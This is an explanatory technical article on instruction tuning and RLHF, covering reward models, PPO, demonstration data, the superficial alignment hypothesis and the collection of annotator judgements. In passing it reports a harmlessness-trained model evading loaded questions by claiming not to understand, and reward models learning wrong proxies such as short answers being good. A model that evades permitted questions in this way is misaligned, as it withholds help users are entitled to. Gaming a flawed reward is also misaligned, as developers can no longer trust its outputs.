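# Instruction tuning and feedback pipelines for text generation: data, objectives and limitations

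## What is a feedback pipeline for text generation?

A feedback pipeline for text generation is a series of training stages that turns a model that predicts text into one that carries out requests. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They train it on example answers, collect judgements of the answers it then produces, and use those judgements to train it further. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

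Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised RLHF in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games, and other researchers soon applied it to summarising text. OpenAI then brought it to a commercial product with InstructGPT, a retrained version of its GPT-3 language model. InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's paid programming interface in January 2022 (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). The research paper behind it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is still the usual reference for how the stages fit together. A year later, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

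### Predicting the next token

In its technical sense a language model is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the same multiplication runs over every token:

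$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token *t*.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, sets the weights by maximum likelihood. It searches for the θ that makes the training text as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log *P* over all its tokens. If the next token in the example were "all", the loss for that token would be −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it were "that", the loss would be about 2.53. Lowering this loss across trillions of tokens requires considerable knowledge. A model that gives a high probability to the correct word after "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and it can learn geography, literary history and the prejudices of writers from similar sentences. But the loss depends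 only on which token came next, not on whether the text is true or useful to a person with a question.

Such a model can still answer a question when the answer is a likely continuation of the text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". The training text contains many lists of questions with their answers, so "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after it. For other requests, the likely continuation may not be an answer. In an example published by OpenAI, GPT-3 was prompted to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. It responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old, then similar requests for relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable guess about the next lines of a web page, since a page with one such request may well be a list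 of them, but it isn't what the user wanted. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform" (*An AI to follow instructions*, Axios, 2022).

Better prompts close some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but most of it remains. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and their team kept the best one. In comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues, hired judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time.

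### One request, from demonstration to answer

The moon-landing request can serve to show what happened in between. (The walk-through is a simplification: Ouyang and colleagues built a different set of prompts for each training stage, so one request need not pass through them all.)

The pipeline begins with a person writing an answer to a prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers in the literature, to write such demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For a prompt about the moon landing, a demonstration might open with "Some people went", as in Bunescu's course slides, *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*. Supervised training then continues much as before, except that the model now learns to predict the tokens of the answer. This step is called instruction tuning, and the resulting model produces answers where GPT-3 produced more requests.

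Next, the tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in OpenAI's case, and a labeler ranks them. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for language generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives an example about the moon landing in which an answer that starts "People went to the" ranks above one that starts "The moon is a satellite". Ranking is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, an advantage that Casper and colleagues consider central to RLHF.

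OpenAI collected rankings from 40 labelers for about 33,000 prompts. These are too few for the training algorithm, which needs a score for every answer it tries out, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to supply the scores. They took a copy of the tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its computations into token probabilities, and trained it to return a single number for a prompt and a complete answer, with higher numbers for the answers that labelers had preferred. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a text generator of 175 billion, partly to save computing time and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

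The last training stage uses 31,000 prompts without human labels. The text generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes an answer to the moon-landing request. The reward model scores the answer, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, weighted by β, reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the tuned model. Developers can then collect rankings of the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, though most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models.

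After training, the finished model is used to answer requests, a stage called inference. A user types the request, and the policy draws one token after another from its distribution, as GPT-3 did. The weights no longer change, and in this basic arrangement the reward model does not run, so the labelers' judgements can affect the answer only through the trained weights.

Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured the InstructGPT models at about the same rate. OpenAI said the whole fine-tuning procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and for that reason described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, more than adding new ones.

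Developers have since added to this pattern. Jurafsky and Martin list instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning as the parts of post-training, the usual name for all training after pretraining. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) covers both RLHF and training on verifiable rewards, where a check such as a unit test or a known answer replaces the learned reward model.

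### Two meanings of "critic"

The InstructGPT recipe includes a value function, which is easy to confuse with the reward model. PPO is an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. The value function estimates the reward the policy will receive from the point it has reached, which for text is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. For example, after "People went to the moon, and they", the value function might predict a final score of 1.2. If the finished answer scores 1.8, the algorithm can credit the tokens that followed for the higher score.

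*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a generic RLHF algorithm in which the policy, the critic and the reward model have separate parameters. In each round, people's feedback updates the reward model, which then supplies the training signal for the policy and the critic, so the critic learns about human preferences indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their critic, also called a value function, from the reward model's weights, but the two still have different functions. The reward model scores a complete answer, while the critic predicts the score that an unfinished answer will receive.

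In the wider sense, a critic is any component that evaluates answers, such as a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a program that runs tests. The question of why the critic is no longer used at inference concerns this wider sense. A critic in the narrow sense is called a value network.

### Feedback as a function

A ranking is only one kind of judgement. Fernandes and colleagues cover work on summarisation, translation, dialogue and image captioning, much of it older than chat assistants, and they needed a definition loose enough for all of it. They treat feedback as a function *h* that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns some feedback:

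$$f = h(x, y_1, \ldots, y_n), \qquad f \in \mathcal{F}$$

Here *x* is the input, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the outputs, *f* is the feedback on them, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all feedback that *h* can return. If there is one output and $\mathcal{F} = \{0, 1\}$, *h* labels the output good or bad. If there are several outputs and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of their possible orderings, *h* ranks them. $\mathcal{F}$ can also be a set of written comments. Demonstrations don't fit this form, because the person writing one has no output to judge. A reward model fits as an approximation of *h* that always returns a number, even if people gave rankings.

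The definition omits the person who judges the output. Fernandes and colleagues concede that different people may contradict each other about the same output, and that one function may not capture this. Casper and colleagues include the person and a term for random noise in their version, but warn that it still departs from reality in several ways. Fernandes and colleagues also leave out approaches such as active learning, in which the system interacts with people to improve its learning.

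*Bridging the Gap* (2023 preprint) classifies uses of feedback by the feedback's format, its objective, when developers use it, and how they model it.

The format of feedback determines how much information it carries. In one of the survey's examples, a system translates a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A judge could give this translation a score of 0.7, mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error, or correct both words. The score is the easiest of these to train on, but it doesn't show that the translation reverses the meaning.

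The objective is usually either helpfulness, which includes doing the task well and following instructions, or harmlessness, such as avoiding toxic text. The two can conflict, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues name honesty as a third aim, but the survey covers it only briefly because the studies it reviews do not address it directly.

The remaining two axes concern where the feedback goes. Developers can apply it in training, where it changes the weights, or during decoding, the step at inference that turns the model's probabilities into an actual text. And they can use people's feedback itself or a model that imitates it, which is often the only affordable choice. Together the two axes give four combinations, here with one example each:

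| | In training | During decoding |
|---|---|---|
| **People's own feedback** | Train the generator on translations that people marked as good | Store past corrections and add the relevant ones to the prompt |
| **A model of the feedback** | Train the policy against a reward model, as with InstructGPT | Generate many answers and let the reward model choose |

The last of these is best-of-n, in which the system samples *n* answers to one prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It needs the same reward model as the InstructGPT recipe but does not change the generator's weights.

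### Where the process can go wrong

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into three connected processes, collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the policy, and group its problems the same way. With the moon-landing request, the feedback is at fault if a labeler prefers a charming answer that gets a fact wrong. Even if the labelers judge well, the reward model might wrongly learn from their judgments that short answers are good. And even if the reward is sound on every training prompt, the policy can still behave badly on other kinds of prompts. A further group of problems arises because the reward model and the policy learn together, and each affects the data or signal the other receives. Within each group, Casper and colleagues distinguish between problems that better methods could solve and problems that would require something other than RLHF.

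They cover a narrower range of techniques than Fernandes and colleagues, dealing mainly with large language models and only with RLHF and its close relatives. Their purpose is broader, though, and they also discuss other safety measures that could complement RLHF and what companies should disclose about their training.

The survey *Bridging the Gap* appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in December 2023. The survey by Casper and colleagues appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year. It was also a poster at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, which lists the names in a different order, so a citation of Rando, Wang and colleagues (2025) may well refer to the same paper.

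Kaufmann and colleagues, who review RLHF in robotics and games as well as text, compare the surveys by Casper and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues. They recommend the first as further reading on open problems. They note that the second covers some language-specific topics outside the scope of their own review, such as the use of feedback models at generation time.

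## What does training on demonstrations teach a model?

Instruction tuning keeps the objective of pretraining and applies it to demonstrations. For an instruction *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. Developers usually leave the instruction's own tokens out of the sum. The model still reads them as context for every prediction, but an assistant has little use for skill at predicting what users will ask.

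### The loss for a three-token answer

Suppose the instruction is the moon-landing request and the whole answer is "Some people went". With invented probabilities, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Token | Probability before tuning | Loss | Probability after tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| people | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| went | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
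| Whole answer | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The losses add because the probabilities multiply (the rows are rounded, so the sums are off by 0.01). Training lowers the total loss by 3.69, and 2.30 of that comes from the first token, where the pretrained model predicted another request. Once the answer has begun with "Some people", training makes less difference because the model was already pretrained on text about the moon.

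The model computes a raw score for every possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. So the step raises the score of "Some" and lowers the score of a token that would begin another request. It also lowers the score of "Astronauts", although that word could have begun an equally good answer.

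### Sources of demonstrations

Existing datasets are the cheapest source of demonstrations. By 2021 researchers had built many for single language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For FLAN, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google wrote templates that turned these records into instructions, with the review placed in a question and its existing label used as the answer. Victor Sanh and colleagues used a similar method for T0. Both teams tested their models on kinds of task excluded from training and found that training on some instructions improved performance on others. The method produces many examples with known answers, but few people use a chat assistant for tasks like labelling film reviews.

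The demonstrations that OpenAI's hired labelers wrote for InstructGPT came closer to what users ask for, but a person had to write every answer. In 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues automated most of this work with Self-Instruct. They showed a language model a few tasks written by people, had it generate new instructions and then answers to them, filtered out near-duplicates, and trained the model on the rest. Stanford's Alpaca project soon used a variant of this method to produce 52,000 examples.

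All of these sources survive in current practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the full mixture for its Instruct model, which answers directly, without a long written-out chain of reasoning. It contains 2,152,112 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
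| Chat and precise instruction following | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Tables and hardcoded answers | 5,069 | 0.2% |

People still supply many of the prompts. The largest chat source is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, which provides 302,406 prompts. The answers come largely from other models. The developers replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones by GPT-4.1. For most of the tool-use examples, a language model also wrote the user's request and the tool's response.

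The Instruct model also builds on an earlier set of demonstrations. Its training starts from a sibling model that had already learned to imitate about 2.27 million examples with long reasoning traces (at the 7-billion-parameter size). In a trial at that size, starting from the sibling raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, even though the Instruct model does not write such traces.

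The mixture of training data affects which skills improve and which get worse. On an earlier Olmo model, the developers added one category of data at a time to a base of 100,000 examples. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to everyday requests, from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding mathematics data raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval, which tests exact compliance with instructions, from 61.7 to 54.0.

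### LIMA and the superficial alignment claim

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how few demonstrations would be enough. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of existing language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform answers, all in the voice of a helpful assistant, so they excluded Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

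Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues found that training on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the answers. Filtering the data for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade, given by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA itself was tuned on a thousand single-turn examples, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues and tuned again, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how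 conversation works, so it must have learned most of that already.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from such results, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here means making a model behave as an assistant. Zhou and colleagues report that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a poor answer from their model, LIMA. With only 13 safety examples in training, LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

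### Which tokens change

If tuning mostly teaches style, a tuned model should choose different words from its pretrained original only where the choice affects style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-Chat answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama 2 the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

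The untuned model ranked the token chosen by the tuned model, Llama-2-Chat, first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% shifted positions. The tokens there were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "cannot" and "Remember", and they clustered near the start of the answer. Names and facts were mostly unshifted. Llama-2-Chat had been through RLHF as well as instruction tuning, but results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned model had learned from demonstrations alone.

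This is good evidence that the facts in an answer usually come from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that tuning does little, because at every position the untuned model is continuing text that the tuned model wrote. On its own, the untuned model might never have begun an answer. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is still about 16 tokens, and a "cannot" among them can turn a helpful answer into a refusal.

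Lin and colleagues then replaced tuning with a prompt. They put a general instruction and three carefully styled examples before each request, and reported that untuned models then matched or surpassed Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on their test set. OpenAI had much less success with a prefix on GPT-3.

Later token counts show similar proportions. *Nudging* (2024) also finds that tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo differ more often where the untuned model is uncertain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same method to reasoning and mathematics, and finds 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted after supervised training. Reinforcement learning changed the original model less.

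### Is it only style?

Mathematics is a harder test of the claim, because an answer can have the right style and still be wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

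That reversal also weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences between answers and on ChatGPT's grades. Because these measures respond so strongly to style, they could easily level off while accuracy still had room to improve.

Raghavendra and colleagues found no such levelling off when they measured accuracy. Across the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

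$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

so that each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$, within the range they tested (at most 10,000 examples). They also sorted the mistakes. Errors of format had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full training set.

Raghavendra and colleagues write that tuned models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", and their data can't show which happened. A pretrained model may already contain a method for word problems but use it unreliably until a few thousand examples make its use consistent. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) approaches the question by adding only the superficial part of tuning to an untuned model and comparing the result with the fully tuned model. The superficial part accounted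 for much of the effect on safety and toxicity, but not for all of tuning's effects.

Much of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

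A task's complexity, given a model, can be defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain training examples, a small set of changed weights or a prompt, so LIMA's thousand examples and Lin's three can be measured on the same scale. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

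Nobody can compute the true minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. Using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, they found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks. Reaching the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes with a model fresh from pretraining, but far less after post-training. On this account, pretraining puts the performance within reach and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. They set no threshold for what counts as "superficial", and a developer who needs the last twenty points of accuracy would not consider gigabytes superficial.

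### What imitation cannot express

A demonstration doesn't show a model which mistakes to avoid. A labeler may know that models tend to confuse the first moon landing with the first orbit of the moon, but can only write the correct answer. Training on that answer lowers the probability of the confused answer and of every good alternative by the same rule, because none of them match the demonstration.

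The loss also gives each demonstrated token the same weight. If the demonstration gives the year as 1969, a model that predicts 1968 has a high loss on one or two tokens. A model that predicts the correct year in a differently worded sentence has a high loss on many more, although a reader would much prefer its answer. Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect when they continued to train LIMA. Its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while ChatGPT gave LIMA's own answers higher grades, so they chose the final version by hand.

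Then there is the quality of the demonstrator. If the people who write demonstrations produce answers with probabilities $q(y \mid x)$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of *q*, measures how varied their answers are and does not depend on the model. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. Perfect training therefore reproduces the demonstrators along with their errors. If one in ten of them gives the year as 1968, so will one in ten of the model's sampled answers. (Greedy decoding would pick 1969 every time, so an imitator can beat its average teacher where the teachers' errors are in the minority.)

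*Olmo 3* reports that, near this ceiling, answers that no longer help a model as demonstrations can still help as one side of a comparison. Its developers started with a model that had already imitated a large set of reasoning traces. Training it further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made it worse. They then paired answers of the same kind with worse ones and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9 and on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 73.5 to 76.0, though IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

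A last difficulty is that the model learns to predict each token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, but in use it must predict from its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning from outside texts off-policy and point out that it can introduce behaviour the model would not yet reliably produce by itself. However, the model gets no practice in continuing from its own text, including errors such as a slip in the second line of a calculation. A small departure can then lead the rest of the answer far from anything in the demonstrations.

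### Imitating answers that people liked

The simplest way to use feedback changes only where the demonstrations come from. The model writes the answers, people mark them good or bad, and the developer trains on the good ones with the same loss as before. With $\mathcal{D}^+$ for the set of approved pairs, Fernandes and colleagues write the objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y) \in \mathcal{D}^+} -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

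Li and colleagues (2017) trained on a dialogue model's answers that people had marked as correct, and Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) did the same with translations. Glaese and colleagues (2022) trained on dialogues that people preferred and that complied with a set of written rules. In a variant by Scheurer and colleagues (2022), people write what is wrong with a text, and the model uses their comments to generate improved versions. A program can also judge the outputs. For one part of its coding data, the Olmo team had another model write up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those that passed automatic tests.

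Training on approved answers from the model itself eases two of the problems above. The model trains on text it produces, and people need only recognise a good answer, not write one. But the model must already produce good answers some of the time, because a prompt on which every attempt fails adds nothing to $\mathcal{D}^+$.

Training a model only on its approved answers discards most of the feedback. If people approve three answers out of ten, the other seven have no effect on the weights, although they show which mistakes the model makes. If people score the answers, one that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one. If people rank them, training on only the top answer ignores the order of the rest, and the top answer may still be bad.

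## How are judgements of model outputs collected?

What a judgement can teach depends first on its form. Suppose a model answers the moon-landing request with "In 1968 three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket, and two of them walked around and picked up rocks." The answer suits a 6 year old, but the landing was in 1969. People could judge it in any of these ways:

| Format | Judgement of this answer | What it conveys | What it costs |
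|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | Overall quality | Little time, but people need a shared idea of what 0.7 means |
| Ranking | Better than an answer about the moon's orbit | Which answer is better | Reading a second answer |
| Separate qualities | Clarity 4 out of 4, correctness 2 out of 4 | Which quality falls short | One decision per quality |
| Marked error span | "1968": major error of accuracy | The place, type and severity of the error | Close reading by someone who knows the scheme |
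| Correction | "1968" becomes "1969" | What the answer should have been | Knowing the right answer and writing it |
| Written comment | "Right for a child, but the year is wrong." | The reason for the judgement | Writing time, and work to turn the comment into a training signal |

People score outputs less consistently than they rank them. One person may give an answer 0.7 where another would give it 0.5. Casper and colleagues add that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, and that scores shift with the order in which examples appear. Scores may also fail to separate two answers of similar quality.

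Judges can rank answers without a shared scale, and one ranking of *n* answers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. However, a ranking doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues illustrate this loss with two types of output. Type A is always worth 1 to the judge. Type B is worth 10 in the 40% of cases where the judge notices its value, and seems worth 0 in the rest. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B averages 4.

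Judges can also rate several qualities of one answer. HelpSteer, one of the training sets in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), contains people's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers.

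The practice of marking error spans comes from translation, where professional translators label each error with a type and a severity. Correcting an answer takes similar skill, but it also produces a comparison, since the corrected answer should be better than the original. Comments give the most information but are the easiest to misunderstand, because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. Consistency is hard to measure for corrections and comments, because two people can fix the same sentence in different words, or comment on different faults, without disagreeing.

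Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between the richness and efficiency of human feedback, which they class as a fundamental limit of RLHF. A detailed judgement gives more information about one answer, but a fixed budget covers fewer of them, and comments are harder to use for training a reward model than choices. Developers have mostly chosen efficiency. Fernandes and colleagues found in 2023 that most datasets held rankings or scores, although studies of people who teach machines suggest that they would rather give richer feedback. Long conversations also take more time to judge than single answers, and Casper and colleagues expect this to make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

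### Two documented collections

OpenAI has described in detail how it collected judgements for InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) does the same for the data that Anthropic released as HH-RLHF.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | About 40 contractors, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI | US workers on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks |
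| Prompts | 6,623 from labelers, 26,584 from customers | Whatever the workers chose to type |
| Answers shown | 4 to 9 | 2 |
| Judgement | Ranking, with ties | Choice, with its strength |
| Size | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness |

Collecting judgements starts with prompts. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI first asked its labelers to write some. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access. Customers' prompts later replaced most of these. They came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that it might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal information and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. Requests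 to write something made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts in the ranking data, and open questions made up 12.4%. At least 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts. They opened a chat and asked for help with anything they liked, so the data covers the topics that interested them.

Next, a model produces the answers. Anthropic's workers saw two answers at each turn, either from the same model or from different ones. They chose one and continued the conversation from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation.

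The annotators also need instructions. OpenAI wrote detailed ones, revised them when they proved confusing, and answered questions in a shared chat room. During training, labelers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. The same labeler could therefore prefer a helpful answer with some risk of harm during training but rank it below a safer one in the final evaluations.

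Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them, in a page of advanced instructions, that the model often invented web addresses, but workers still often preferred answers with broken links.

For the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more* harmful of its two answers. Developers can reverse these labels for training. The conversation continued from the chosen answer, so these dialogues became more harmful as they went on, while the helpfulness dialogues became more helpful. Bai and colleagues believed that this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue the conversation from the better answer. In several of their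 published samples, the trained model responded to loaded questions by saying that it didn't understand.

Anthropic repeated the cycle with better models, collecting data in three phases. In the first, an early model trained without preference data produced the answers for 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 answers, which produced another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the last phase, workers talked to models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

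The updates were meant to collect comparisons between good answers, which early models rarely produce. Models trained on the updated data did better, but Bai and colleagues caution that their workers probably improved over the same period.

### How often people agree

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Casper and colleagues compile rates from 63% to 77% across three projects. The lowest, 63%, is between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data.

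Two people who choose at random between two answers already agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, observed agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26 and 77% gives 0.54. Kappa also allows comparison with older work that used a different format. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), labelers picked the best of four texts, and the researchers agreed with them 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. These rates are much lower than Anthropic's, but chance agreement is also lower, at 25%, so the kappas are 0.17 and 0.28.

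Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the comparison as on who is judging. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. So people can settle many of these disagreements by talking, though one person may also give way to another.

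This makes agreement a poor test of a single annotator. Researchers often control quality by labelling a small "golden" set themselves and checking everyone else against it. Anthropic found this hard to apply to open conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the model's two answers were harder to tell apart. Workers' skill at reviewing other people's conversations also did not reliably predict the quality of their own. The company relied on spot checks of how well workers wrote.

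Collecting several labels per comparison helps somewhat. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Suppose each person is independently right with probability *q*. Two people then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 72% agreement implies that *q* is about 0.83. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with one equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If this model is right, much of the disagreement comes from individual slips, which collecting three labels can reduce at three times the price. The calculation doesn't account for mistakes that labelers and researchers share, and it treats every disagreement as an error, which is wrong where people want different things.

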